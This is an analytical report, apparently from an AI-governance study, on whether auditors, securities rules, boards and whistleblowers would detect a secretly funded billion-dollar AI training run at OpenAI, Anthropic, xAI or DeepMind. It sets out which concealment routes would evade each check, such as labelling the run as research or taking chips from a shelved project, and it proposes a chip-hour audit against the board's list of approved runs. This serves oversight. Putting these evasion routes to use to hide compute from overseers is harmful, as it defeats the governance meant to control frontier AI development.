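The ban on false records, the requirement for an independent audit committee and the legal protection for employees who complain depend on whether a company has registered its shares with the SEC. OpenAI is still outside these rules, Anthropic and xAI came under them in 2026, and Google DeepMind has been covered since Google bought it in 2014.

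### Who audits each laboratory, and who sees the accounts

OpenAI is private but has begun to go public. Cape Fear Advisors' *OpenAI, adding it up* reports that the company confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the SEC on June 8, 2026. *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026) reports that finance chief Sarah Friar told staff in August to expect a listing in 2027 or sooner.

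Anthropic made its filing public on October 26. The SEC declared it effective on November 18 (Anthropic, 2026), and the shares began trading on Nasdaq the next day. The sale raised more than $81.3 billion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). SpaceX's June offering raised $75 billion before the banks took up extra shares, according to the same article. SpaceX had merged with xAI that February.

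| | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI, in SpaceX | Google DeepMind, in Alphabet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Private, draft filing with the SEC | Listed since November 2026 | Parent listed since June 2026 | Parent listed since 2004 |
| Auditor | Deloitte Ireland for the Irish subsidiary | A PCAOB-registered firm | A PCAOB-registered firm | Ernst & Young |
| Audit standard | Private-company standard; PCAOB standards for accounts in an SEC registration | PCAOB | PCAOB | PCAOB |
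| Audit committee | Not required by the SEC | Required | Required | Required |
| Who receives the accounts | Investors, lenders, SEC staff | Anyone | Anyone | Anyone |
| Ban on false records | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Auditor's opinion on controls | No | From early 2028 | From early 2028 | Every year |
| Complaints procedure and section 806 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, but probably not section 806 for staff in London |

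Deloitte Ireland signed its audit report on OpenAI Ireland's 2024 accounts in July 2025 (OpenAI Ireland, 2025). Corporate groups often use one audit firm throughout, so Deloitte may audit the parent company too, but that is a guess.

An OpenAI insider who writes "inference capacity" on a purchase request for a secret run does not break the SEC's books-and-records rule. Two other laws apply to private companies, but neither covers a false label that stays inside the finance system. Rule 10b-5, the SEC's general ban on securities fraud, covers private share sales, so an executive who lied to investors about the company's research while raising money could face a case. California's SB 53 bars frontier developers, listed or not, from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk from their models.

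An OpenAI engineer who objected would also have less protection than one at Anthropic. Section 806 would not apply, although the SEC can pay informants for tips about private companies. The SEC's ban on agreements that stop people from contacting it also covers private companies. In July 2024, whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's agreements with its staff. DeepMind staff in London would probably have to use British whistleblowing law, since US courts have generally declined to apply section 806 to people who work abroad.

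Going public adds another check before the shares are sold. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, if a registration statement contains a material falsehood, investors can sue the company, its directors, the banks that sell the shares and, for the audited figures, the auditor. Everyone but the company has a defence if they investigated reasonably, so the banks question managers and read the main contracts. In Anthropic's case, the banks had good reason to study the cloud and lease agreements, but much less reason to ask which jobs ran on the chips.

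SEC staff also review the filing and send the company questions. They normally publish this correspondence no sooner than 20 business days after the registration takes effect. From about mid-December 2026, outsiders may therefore learn whether the staff pressed Anthropic to say more about its computing costs.

### Strict rules arrive when the spending is already large

Alphabet operates under the strictest version of these rules and OpenAI under the loosest, but a billion dollars is a noticeable sum at OpenAI and very little money at Alphabet.

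| Company | Annual revenue | $1 billion as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.07 billion | 7.7% |
| Anthropic, at the pace of the third quarter of 2026 | $67 billion | 1.5% |
| SpaceX | Under $100 billion | Over 1% |
| Alphabet, 2025 | Just over $400 billion | About 0.25% |

By this measure the run is about 30 times as large at OpenAI as at Alphabet. An OpenAI finance analyst or auditor is therefore much more likely to notice an unexplained billion dollars, and a false entry of that size would far exceed the auditor's likely threshold. At Alphabet the entry would probably fall below the threshold, but it would be easier to punish. Anyone who knowingly falsified it would be breaking federal law, and an American employee who reported it would have a legal remedy against retaliation.

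The difference in rules matters less if the insiders call the run general research. The accounts are then correct at both companies, and the size of the run helps expose it only if somebody asks what research it was for.

Anthropic and SpaceX partly avoid the trade-off, because they have taken on public-company rules while a billion dollars is still more than 1 percent of their revenue. Anthropic is quickly losing that advantage as it grows. Its revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.585 billion in 2025 (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). A billion-dollar run would have cost 24 times its revenue in 2023, 2.6 times in 2024 and 22 percent in 2025. Nobody could have hidden a run that size in 2023, because the company would have had to raise the money for it. By the time the ban on false records applied to Anthropic, a billion dollars was about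 five days' revenue.

OpenAI will probably do the same. If it lists in 2027, the records rule will apply only to what its staff write from then on, so it will not cover the labels on a run that ended in 2026. The auditor would still examine earlier years, because a company of OpenAI's size must give investors three years of audited income statements. This helps keep the totals for those years accurate, but does not protect the descriptions of the items that make them up.

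### The gap before auditors test controls

A newly listed company's first annual report doesn't have to include an auditor's opinion on its internal controls or its managers' own assessment of them. The SEC allows the delay because a first assessment takes a lot of work and a company preparing to list is already busy.

Anthropic's first annual report will cover 2026 and is due by the end of March 2027. An outside auditor's opinion on the company's controls should first appear in the report for 2027, which is due around the end of February 2028. SpaceX is on the same timetable, although it listed five months earlier. Anthropic's shares will therefore have traded for about 15 months, and SpaceX's for about 20, before either company receives such an opinion. Anthropic's 15 months would be long enough for four consecutive 100-day training runs.

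Companies with annual revenue under $1.235 billion can list as "emerging growth companies" and go without the auditor's opinion on controls for up to five years. Anthropic and SpaceX are too big to qualify for this longer delay, and both left the "emerging growth company" box blank on the covers of their filings. OpenAI will also be too big.

The duty to have adequate controls and the ban on evading them both apply from the start, and only the outside test of those controls is missing. Executives must also certify the accounts from the first report, although at first they may leave out the statement that they designed internal controls over financial reporting.

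How much the gap helps insiders depends on what they falsely claim the chips are doing. If they take chips assigned to serving customers and leave the tags unchanged, an auditor testing controls might report a material weakness in the tagging system before finding any false tag. Until 2028, the auditor of either company can skip that test if it checks the split between research and customers another way. If the insiders take chips from a shelved research project, the test would probably not catch them even in 2028.

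Anthropic's audit committee needs only one fully independent member until mid-February 2027, and the company has until November 2027 to make the whole committee independent. SpaceX has until June 2027 to do the same.

### Founders who control the votes

Nasdaq calls a company "controlled" if one person, group or company holds more than half the votes for electing directors. Anthropic and SpaceX both describe themselves as controlled companies, and SpaceX has said it intends to use the exemptions available to such companies.

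| Requirement | Does controlled status excuse it? |
|---|---|
| A majority of independent directors on the board | Yes |
| Independent directors decide executives' pay | Yes |
| Independent directors choose or recommend new directors | Yes |
| An audit committee of at least three independent directors | No |
| A complaints procedure and a budget for outside advisers | No |
| Regular meetings of the independent directors alone | No |
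| Accurate records, adequate controls and an outside audit | No |

The exemptions don't change the audit committee's powers, but they weaken the board it reports to. A committee at SpaceX that found a secret run could hire engineers, question Elon Musk and report to the full board, but most of the directors might not be independent. Musk is chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman. According to SpaceX's filing, his Class B shares let him elect a majority of the board, and he can elect the rest while he holds most of the combined votes. A director who pressed him too hard could therefore lose their seat at the next election.

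Shareholders may not be able to make up for this in court. Under a Texas law passed in 2025, listed companies incorporated in the state can set a minimum stake, as high as 3 percent of the shares, that a shareholder or group of shareholders must own before suing directors on the company's behalf. SpaceX is a Texas corporation, and 3 percent of a company worth more than a trillion dollars is over $30 billion of stock.

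Anthropic's founders have less power over the board, because the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects and removes the majority of directors. A director who investigated a founder could keep the seat as long as the trustees agreed. However, Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust, which would weaken this protection. He also thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety. That would still suit it to this task, because investigating unapproved spending is ordinary corporate governance.

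Anthropic may have few directors to choose from for its audit committee, which needs three members. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous writer, shows six directors and a vacancy shortly before the company's listing. Two of the six, Dario and Daniela Amodei, are executives and can't serve on the committee, which leaves Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan and Yasmin Razavi. Liddell was once Microsoft's chief financial officer, so at least one candidate knows how to run a large company's accounts.

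The charter at that time also let the chief executive break a tied board vote. If the six directors had split evenly over whether to investigate the chief executive, the chief executive would have decided. An audit committee can avoid that problem by starting an investigation without asking the full board.

Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold about half of its votes. They too could replace directors they disliked, but Alphabet has had a full set of public-company controls for two decades, and neither founder is its chief executive.

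### Would any published figure isolate training?

Besides its income statement, a listed company with several businesses must report the revenue and profit of each large one as a separate segment. A business generally has to be reported if the company's top decision-maker reviews its results separately and it makes up at least 10 percent of the group's revenue, profit or assets. SpaceX recorded about $5 billion of revenue from one computing customer in a single quarter, so its AI business should easily meet the 10 percent threshold.

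A billion dollars of spending is easier for outsiders to notice in a segment's results than in the whole company's, because the total is smaller. But segment results don't separate training from inference, and SpaceX's AI figures would also include the cost of computing capacity it rents to others.

Since 2024, public companies have also had to disclose each segment's significant expenses, even if they have only one segment. The rule covers expenses that the top decision-maker, usually the chief executive, regularly sees in internal reports. If the chief executive gets a monthly figure for training costs, investors may be entitled to see it. A chief executive who wanted to hide the spending could avoid the disclosure by asking for reports that show only a single total for "research".

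Alphabet comes closest to publishing the right figure. It charges the development of its general AI models to "Alphabet-level activities", which are costs it doesn't assign to any segment. These costs came to about $10.5 billion in its annual report for 2024, so a billion-dollar run would have been nearly 10 percent of them, compared with 0.25 percent of revenue. But the line also includes philanthropy, shared corporate costs and some fines and settlements, and it combines the costs of all the general models, so a billion-dollar rise could have several innocent explanations.

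A new accounting rule, ASU 2024-03, will require public companies to report expenses in more detail, stating how much of each main expense line was employee pay, depreciation, amortisation of intangible assets such as patents, and purchases of inventory. Oil and gas producers have an extra category. The rule applies to financial years that begin after December 15, 2026, so companies that use the calendar year will first publish the breakdown in early 2028, in their reports for 2027. Quarterly breakdowns start later in 2028.

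In version A, where the company buys the chips, the new breakdown would show $1 billion of extra depreciation within research expense after a year-long run. Investors could see for the first time how much of the research expense was depreciation and how much was pay, but they still could not tell a secret model from an announced one. In version B, the breakdown adds very little, because cloud services have no category of their own and fall into the remainder, which the company only has to describe in words. If the insiders in version C take chips from another research project, none of the figures change.

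The accounts of subsidiaries can be more revealing because the totals are smaller. British companies, including DeepMind's main UK company, must file public accounts. For 2020, DeepMind's company reported turnover of £826 million from research for other parts of Alphabet. If Google had charged it for the whole billion-dollar run, then worth about £780 million, its costs would have roughly doubled. An auditor who set materiality at 1 percent of turnover would have used a threshold of about £8 million, compared with more than a billion dollars for the group.

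This would help only if the run were charged to the UK company. If Google did the run on its own chips in Oregon and kept the cost in its American accounts, the British accounts would show only the pay of any London researchers who worked on it. One part of a group can reveal little about the rest. For example, OpenAI's Irish subsidiary reported a profit for 2024, when OpenAI as a whole lost about $5 billion.

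None of these disclosures would isolate the cost of training, let alone the cost of a single training run. A company could publish that number voluntarily, but it would also be useful to competitors.

### Who can ask questions at a private company

Private companies still have to satisfy their investors and lenders. Banks usually require audited accounts each year, unaudited accounts each quarter, and signed confirmation that the company has kept its promises about debt and cash. Some can inspect the company's records. A secret training run would break few of these promises unless it left the company short of cash. Lenders who finance chips would want to know that the chips exist, aren't pledged to another lender, and are bringing in money from customers. They could also require reports on how the borrower uses the chips, but which model is being trained doesn't affect the safety of the loan.

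Large investors often negotiate the right to see budgets as well as accounts, and sometimes to inspect the company's books or appoint a director. loops notes that Anthropic's agreement with its investors was not public. Such agreements usually end when a company lists, partly because the SEC restricts what a listed company can tell some investors before others. A listing can therefore weaken this check, since a large shareholder who could once ask for next year's research budget may have to rely on the published accounts.

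Microsoft is the outsider best placed to detect hidden compute spending at OpenAI. It held about 27 percent of OpenAI after its restructuring in October 2025, so it records a share of OpenAI's losses in its own accounts and needs reliable figures to do so. It also received about half of everything OpenAI spent in 2025, which makes it one of the few investors that know both how much a company spent and how many chip-hours it used.

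Yet Microsoft would have little reason to worry about an extra $1 billion. Its 27 percent share of the cost would be $270 million, about 0.2 percent of its profit in the year to June 2026. In version B, Microsoft might also have sold the computing, but cloud contracts normally limit what a provider may learn about a customer's work. If the insiders bought the computing elsewhere, Microsoft might see only a larger research expense in OpenAI's accounts.

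At Anthropic, suppliers who are also shareholders have less power than their stakes suggest. Amazon and Google both own shares, and Rijo counts at least $269 billion of computing that Anthropic has committed to buy from them and Microsoft. But Anthropic says in its filing that its Class N shares, which have no votes except where the law requires them, are held mainly by strategic business partners. A partner who holds only these shares can still ask the company difficult questions, but can't vote to remove its directors.

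Outsiders can piece together some of a private company's finances from the accounts of companies that sell it computing or own part of it. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* did this for Anthropic before the company had published its own figures. The method can reveal a large contract but not what the contract is for.

All these checks are strongest when a company needs more money. Anthropic held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to Rijo, and its own share of the November sale was worth another $79 billion before fees. It could pay for the billion-dollar run with less than 1 percent of the June balance, without borrowing or raising money from investors.

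OpenAI must also comply with charity law because a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and owned about a quarter of it after the 2025 restructuring. Charity law forbids using a non-profit's assets for private benefit, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who reviewed the restructuring, can investigate and sue. An executive who used OpenAI's chips to build a private model would be taking value from a company that the foundation partly owns. Both attorneys general therefore have a reason to ask about the purpose of spending that a private company's shareholders might overlook.

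California also requires charities with annual revenue of $2 million or more to have audited accounts, which the public can inspect, and an audit committee that excludes their staff. The foundation should fall under this rule. Its accounts might combine the company's spending with its own, and then a billion dollars of hidden compute spending would be included in OpenAI's total costs without being identifiable. Or they might show its stake in the company as a single investment, and then the spending would not appear at all. The attorneys general can demand documents that the public never sees, but they would first need a tip.

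### Changes at the SEC and the PCAOB

American regulators have mostly been loosening these checks since the start of 2025. Of the changes, less frequent reporting would have the clearest effect on the billion-dollar run. In September 2025 President Trump called for companies to report every six months instead of every quarter, and Paul Atkins, the SEC's chair, supported him.

A 100-day run lasts slightly longer than a quarter, so quarterly figures give investors a good chance of seeing a jump in costs. The jump would be harder to see if companies reported only every six months. An extra $1 billion would have been 18 percent of Anthropic's computing expense for the second quarter of 2026 but only 11 percent for the first half of the year. Managers and directors would still get monthly reports, so outsiders would be the ones to lose information.

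The government has also shown less interest in enforcing the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which contains the records rule. In February 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to pause new cases under the act. The department resumed in June with narrower priorities, such as cartels and harm to American companies. Both steps were aimed at foreign bribery, and the accounting rules remain in force. Prosecutors normally have at least five years to bring a case, so an executive who falsified a record in 2026 could still be prosecuted under the next administration.

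In June 2025 a budget bill would have abolished the PCAOB and moved its work to the SEC, but the Senate's rules official found that the provision didn't belong in that kind of bill. The PCAOB's chair left in July at the SEC's request, and the SEC later cut the PCAOB's 2026 budget by about 9 percent. With less money, the PCAOB may inspect fewer audits or inspect them less thoroughly. It has never inspected audits of private companies, so an inspector could examine the audit of Anthropic's 2026 accounts but not an ordinary private audit of OpenAI. For private audits, accounting firms review samples of one another's work every three years.

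In February 2025 the PCAOB also withdrew two rules that would have required audit firms to report more about themselves, including how many hours senior staff spend on audits and how often staff leave. An audit committee could have used those figures to compare its auditor with others. In August 2025 the PCAOB postponed a new standard on audit firms' quality control by a year, to December 2026.

A third proposal, made by the PCAOB in 2023, would have required auditors to actively look for breaches of any law that could materially affect a company's accounts. Auditors now mostly respond to signs they happen to find. Companies and audit firms objected to the cost, and the PCAOB put the plan on hold in late 2024. The plan would have done little about a secret run, because the maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, which is immaterial to every company in the comparison.

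Clearer PCAOB rules, which apply to financial years that began on or after December 15, 2025, help auditors who use software to analyse a company's electronic records. If the software picks out unusual items, the auditor must investigate whether they point to a misstatement or a weak control. An auditor could use such software to check every computing job tagged as customer service for those that handled no requests, whereas a traditional sample might cover 25 blocks of chip-hours. The rules don't require this test, and it would miss a run tagged as research.

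## How concealed spending and accounting fraud have been discovered in the past

Employees have exposed more frauds than external auditors or regulators, according to the two main studies of how frauds come to light. A hidden training run needs engineers, so this is a reason to expect someone to report it. But nearly all the frauds in those studies enriched somebody or misled investors, and a hidden run would not have to do either.

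### Tips and audits

*Occupational Fraud 2026* is the latest survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators. Each member described the largest fraud against an employer that they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. They had to have finished the investigation and be reasonably sure who was responsible. The ACFE received 10,276 responses and could use 2,402.

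| How the fraud first came to light | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Tip | 43% |
| Internal audit | 15% |
| Management review | 13% |
| Examining documents | 5% |
| Reconciling accounts | 5% |
| Accident | 4% |
| Automated monitoring of transactions | 3% |
| External audit | 2% |
| Other routes | 10% |

Employees supplied 55 percent of the tips, customers 21 percent and suppliers 11 percent.

An external auditor would have a much better chance of catching a billion-dollar misstatement than the 2 percent figure suggests. That figure is low even though 83 percent of the victims had an outside firm auditing their accounts. But the median loss was $104,000, less than a thousandth of the estimated materiality threshold for OpenAI, and auditors don't plan their work to find errors that small. Also, only 6 percent of the cases involved false financial statements, the kind of fraud external auditors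 are supposed to catch.

The figure for internal audit may be too high. Internal auditors made up 22 percent of the respondents and external auditors only 2 percent, and people probably remember the frauds they found themselves.

### Who exposed fraud at large companies

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) investigated who first exposed 216 alleged frauds at US companies with at least $750 million of assets. They drew the cases from 2,171 shareholder lawsuits filed between 1996 and 2004. Among other exclusions, they dropped lawsuits that a judge had dismissed or that had settled for less than $3 million, to filter out frivolous claims. They then read about 800 news articles on each alleged fraud. For Enron, they credited the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee usually called the whistleblower.

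Employees exposed 17 percent of the frauds in Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), the media 13 percent, regulators outside finance 13 percent, auditors 10 percent, the SEC 7 percent, and shareholders and law firms 3 percent each. Judging by the researchers' summary, these seem to be shares of only the frauds that someone other than the company revealed. The researchers note that an employee may have secretly tipped off some of the journalists and others they credited, so the share for employees could be higher.

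The share of frauds discovered by auditors rose from 6 percent to 24 percent after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, when a new standard made auditors more responsible for looking for fraud. They had little commercial reason to look for it, because an auditor who exposed a client's fraud was more likely to lose the client than one who didn't.

Employees often fared worse after exposing fraud. They stayed anonymous in 45 percent of the cases they exposed. Of those who were named, 82 percent said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or seen their duties change significantly.

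Financial rewards seem to encourage employees to report fraud. In healthcare, employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds, compared with 14 percent in other industries. Healthcare companies bill the government heavily, and a federal law gives people who report fraud against the government 15 to 30 percent of the money recovered. The successful claimants in the study received $46.7 million on average. An engineer who reported a hidden AI run could not expect a reward under that law unless the run defrauded the government.

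### The frauds nobody found

Both studies count only discovered frauds. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, used the collapse of the audit firm Arthur Andersen to estimate how many frauds went undiscovered. Andersen audited Enron and about a fifth of large US listed companies. After the Enron scandal broke in late 2001, Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, and investors and journalists searched their accounts for similar fraud.

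The researchers counted frauds that had begun before the end of November 2001 and came to light afterwards. They compared Andersen's former clients with other companies:

share of frauds detected in normal times ≤ rate of exposed fraud at other companies ÷ rate of exposed fraud at former Andersen clients

If frauds were discovered at 1 percent of the other companies and 3 percent of Andersen's former clients, normal scrutiny would catch at most a third of frauds. A third is an upper limit because even the extra scrutiny would have missed some frauds.

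The best estimate was that about a third of frauds are detected, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 24 to 45 percent. The estimate varied with the definition of fraud, from 29 percent for frauds that auditors exposed to 52 percent for those that led to SEC accounting enforcement. These figures imply that about 10 percent of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year.

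The comparison works only if Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies. If they were more dishonest, the extra frauds would be partly due to more cheating, and normal scrutiny would catch a larger share of fraud than the estimate suggests. The researchers point to earlier studies that found no such difference. They also concede that these are alleged frauds, since companies settle the lawsuits before a court decides whether anyone meant to deceive.

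A hidden AI run recorded as general research would probably have gone undetected even under the extra scrutiny that Andersen's former clients received, because the recorded amounts would have been correct.

### How often audits fall short

The PCAOB's inspections measure audit quality more directly. Its inspectors count an audit as seriously deficient if the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) reports the latest deficiency rates, which the PCAOB published in August 2026.

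| Audit firm | 2023 inspections | 2024 inspections | 2025 inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| Ernst & Young | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Big Four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |

The PCAOB put the rate across all the firms it inspects, including many small ones, at 39 percent for 2024, down from 46 percent for 2023.

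The Big Four's improvement is so large that George Kramer, a lawyer who spent 12 years at the PCAOB, doubts it in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026). If earlier progress had continued at the same pace, the 2025 rate would have been 14 to 17 percent. Kramer puts the odds that chance explains the fall from 20 to 8 percent at 1 in 14,000, and suspects that the PCAOB's new board or the SEC removed findings after the firms objected. He admits this is speculation about a confidential process. Inspectors elsewhere did not see the same improvement. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports that a survey by the international forum of audit regulators found slightly more problems in 2025 than in 2024.

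These rates probably overstate how often audits in general fall short, because inspectors choose most of the audits they review for apparent risk. CAQ's *Audit Insider* (2026) reports only one restatement connected with the 312 audits inspected at the six firms, but a company restates its accounts only if somebody finds the error.

Even a perfect audit would pass a hidden run recorded as research, so a weak audit would help insiders only if they had charged the run to customer service.

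### How WorldCom turned bills into assets

WorldCom is the closest precedent for a company recording billions of dollars under the wrong heading. It was the second-largest long-distance telephone company in the United States, and its biggest expense was "line costs", the fees it paid other companies to carry its customers' calls and data. In the late 1990s it signed long leases for network capacity. When demand fell short, many of these leases still required it to pay for lines it didn't use. Frontier AI companies take a similar risk when they commit to computing capacity years ahead.

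WorldCom reported line costs of about 42 percent of revenue, but the true figure was usually over 50 percent. In 1999 and 2000 its accountants hid part of the difference by drawing down about $3.3 billion that the company had set aside for bills it expected to receive. By early 2001 too little of that money was left, so Scott Sullivan, the chief financial officer, had them record line costs as capital expenditure.

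WorldCom's local offices correctly recorded the bills for rented lines as expenses. After each quarter ended, accountants at headquarters in Mississippi moved hundreds of millions of dollars out of line costs and into asset accounts, including construction in progress. Sullivan argued that the unused lines would bring in revenue later, so their cost belonged in later years. The accounting rules didn't allow this, because WorldCom was only renting the lines and had no asset left once the month it had paid for was over.

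The table gives the amounts WorldCom announced when it admitted the false entries in June 2002.

| Period | Line costs moved to assets | Pre-tax result as reported | Pre-tax result without the false entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2001 | $771 million | | |
| Second quarter of 2001 | $610 million | | |
| Third quarter of 2001 | $743 million | | |
| Fourth quarter of 2001 | $931 million | | |
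| All of 2001 | $3,055 million | $2,393 million profit | $662 million loss |
| First quarter of 2002 | $797 million | $240 million profit | $557 million loss |

The total was $3.85 billion. A special committee of WorldCom's board later found more than $9 billion of false or unsupported entries of all kinds.

A materiality threshold of 5 percent of WorldCom's reported profit for 2001 would have been about $120 million. The false entries for that year came to 25 times as much, so materiality does not explain why Andersen, which audited both WorldCom and Enron, missed them.

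The special committee blamed both Andersen's methods and WorldCom's obstruction. Andersen relied heavily on comparing WorldCom's figures with what it expected and investigating unexpected differences, but there were none to find because Sullivan's staff had adjusted the figures to match the trend. Andersen repeatedly asked for access to the computerised general ledger, where the transfers were visible. WorldCom refused, and Andersen neither insisted nor told the audit committee. WorldCom's staff also altered some of the reports they gave the auditors.

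In 2000 Steven Brabbs, a WorldCom finance executive in London, found that headquarters had cut his division's recorded line costs by $33.6 million without supporting documentation. He told Andersen, but nothing came of it.

Sullivan's method would be harder to use today because auditors must now test journal entries and report such refusals to the audit committee.

### How Cynthia Cooper's team found the entries

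Cynthia Cooper ran WorldCom's internal audit department, which mostly examined operations and left the financial statements to Andersen. She reported to the audit committee, but also to Sullivan. In March 2002 the head of the wireless business complained to her that Sullivan had taken $400 million that the business had set aside to cover customers who didn't pay. Andersen's partner dismissed her questions about it. She went to Max Bobbitt, who chaired the audit committee, and Sullivan backed down.

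By then prosecutors had indicted Andersen over its work for Enron, and Cooper decided that her own team should look at the accounts. In May a colleague in Texas sent Glyn Smith, one of her managers, a local newspaper article about a WorldCom analyst who had lost his job after objecting to a plan to record labour costs as capital expenditure. Smith suggested that the team start its audit of capital expenditure early.

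The auditors soon found that WorldCom had reported about $2 billion of capital expenditure for the first three quarters of 2001 that nobody had authorised. A finance director told them it was "prepaid capacity", a term they did not understand, and referred them to David Myers, the controller.

Gene Morse, another member of the team, had obtained access to the full ledger while helping to test new software. He worked at night because big searches slowed the system and might attract attention. In late May he found a $500 million entry for computer costs with no invoices behind it, and traced similar entries from one account to the next.

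In June, Sullivan asked Cooper to postpone the audit until later in the year. She refused and took the team's findings to Bobbitt and to KPMG, which had replaced Andersen. Then she and Smith went to the accountants' offices and asked for the documents supporting the entries. Betty Vinson, who had made some of the entries, said she had none. Myers admitted the entries had no support.

Sullivan repeated his argument about future revenue to the audit committee, which did not accept it. On June 25, about four weeks after Morse found the $500 million entry, WorldCom announced the false entries and fired Sullivan. It filed for bankruptcy in July. Sullivan pleaded guilty and went to prison. A jury convicted Bernard Ebbers, the former chief executive, in 2005.

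### What the same investigation would find in version A

Suppose Cooper's team investigated the $5 billion cluster in version A, where insiders buy chips for a secret run and describe them as a data-centre expansion.

| What the auditors would check | WorldCom's false assets | The chips in version A |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company get an asset? | No | Yes, and it could show the auditors the serial numbers |
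| Are there invoices? | Only for the use of other companies' lines | Yes, for the chips |
| Did anyone authorise the capital expenditure? | No | Yes, as a data-centre expansion |
| Who made the entries? | Headquarters, after the quarter had ended | The usual staff, as the chips arrived |
| Does the heading follow the rules? | No | Yes |
| Is reported profit right? | No, it was $3.85 billion too high over five quarters | Yes |

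The secret cluster would pass on every line, because a payables clerk at an AI company could produce the whole file on the chips within minutes. Vinson could not produce a document because no document could have shown that a telephone bill was equipment.

Cooper's persistence would be more useful than her tests for finding hidden AI compute spending. She kept asking about "prepaid capacity" because nobody could tell her what it was. The label "research computing" is less likely to raise questions, since everyone at an AI company thinks they know what it means. An internal auditor would have to be unusually stubborn to ask which research the spending was for, and would then need the engineers' records to check the answer.

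### Would an engineer speak up?

The ACFE defines occupational fraud as misusing an employer's resources for personal enrichment. An executive who built a private model on the company's chips would fit that definition, but one who secretly trained a model for the company might not. The most common warning sign in the survey was living beyond one's means, seen in 39 percent of fraudsters, followed by financial difficulties in 29 percent. A secret training run for the company wouldn't make anyone visibly richer. It also wouldn't cheat customers or suppliers, who provided about a third of the tips. Only 15 cases involved a main culprit who worked in research and development.

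The best reason for optimism is the number of people a run needs. Sullivan needed a handful of accountants, whereas a billion-dollar run might need dozens of engineers to prepare the data, keep the chips working and watch the training. If each of them independently has the same chance of reporting it, then:

chance of at least one report = 1 − (1 − chance that one person reports)^number of people

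If each person had a 2 percent chance of making a report, which is an invented figure, the chance of at least one report would be 22 percent with 12 people, 64 percent with 50, and 98 percent with 200.

But people report something only if they think it is wrong, and most of the engineers could believe they were working on an ordinary confidential project that the board had approved. If 200 people work on the run and only 12 know that the board has been kept in the dark, the 22 percent figure applies. Each person's chance of reporting isn't really independent of the others' either, because one reassuring message from a respected executive could keep all 12 quiet.

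Two WorldCom accountants, Betty Vinson and Troy Normand, were so uneasy about the false entries they made in 2000 that they considered resigning. Scott Sullivan, the chief financial officer, talked them out of it, and they went on making false entries until 2002.

The survey contains little evidence that larger groups get caught sooner. Frauds with three or more perpetrators lasted a median of 12 months before discovery, the same as frauds by one person. But those perpetrators were accomplices who usually shared the money and the guilt, and an engineer on a normal salary has less to gain from staying silent about hidden compute spending.

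Only a third of the frauds came to light within six months, and a 100-day training run takes little more than three months. A typical tip would therefore arrive after the insiders already had the finished model, though it could still lead to an investigation.

Whistleblowers in the survey who went directly to a person instead of using a formal channel most often told their own supervisor, who in a case of hidden AI compute spending might be running the secret project. Even after investigators knew about a fraud, the independent audit committee heard about it in only 13 percent of cases and the external auditor in 9 percent. Of the victim organizations, 69 percent had an independent audit committee.

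General fraud training may have little effect on tips. The ACFE recommends it partly because 71 percent of the employees whose tips exposed a fraud worked at organisations that trained their staff. But 67 percent of all victim organisations trained their staff, so the figure would be about the same if training had no effect on tips. A laboratory would probably do better to let engineers check whether the board had approved the run they were working on, so they would know when they had something to report.

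## Matching spending to computing hours: a test of purpose

If a laboratory kept a list of board-approved training runs for its engineers to consult, an auditor could use it to look for hidden runs by tracing spending to chip-hours, chip-hours to projects, and projects to the list. Financial auditors already take the first step when they check that a company received the computing it paid for, but they usually stop there.

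### Tracing the money to the board's list

The auditor begins by comparing payments with chip-hours. For rented computing, the provider's invoices and usage reports show the hours, and the provider can confirm them in writing. For chips the company owns or leases outright, the auditor multiplies the number installed by the hours in the period.

Next come the scheduler's logs, which show the chips each job used, for how long, and for which project. Every chip-hour should fit somewhere in this sum:

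chip-hours available = training + inference + experiments + idle + unexplained

The unexplained part is what remains after the auditor has found evidence for the other four. A company's own dashboard may show it as zero just because engineers labeled every job, so the auditor has to test the labels before trusting the total.

Finally, the auditor checks whether each large training job in the logs is among the runs that executives have told the board about. Suppose insiders honestly label a secret run as training for "Project Heron". The payments match the chip-hours and the chip-hours match the logs, so the auditor finds the run only because it is missing from the list of runs disclosed to the board.

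### The billion-dollar run in a small fleet and a large one

Take a company with 100,000 chips, each available for work 90 percent of the time:

100,000 chips × 8,760 hours × 0.9 = 788 million chip-hours a year

At an assumed price of $2.50 per chip-hour, a billion dollars pays for 400 million chip-hours, or 51 percent of the year's total. The run would need every available chip for about six months, so almost everyone at the company would notice. In a fleet of 2 million chips, the same run would take only 2.5 percent of the year's chip-hours.

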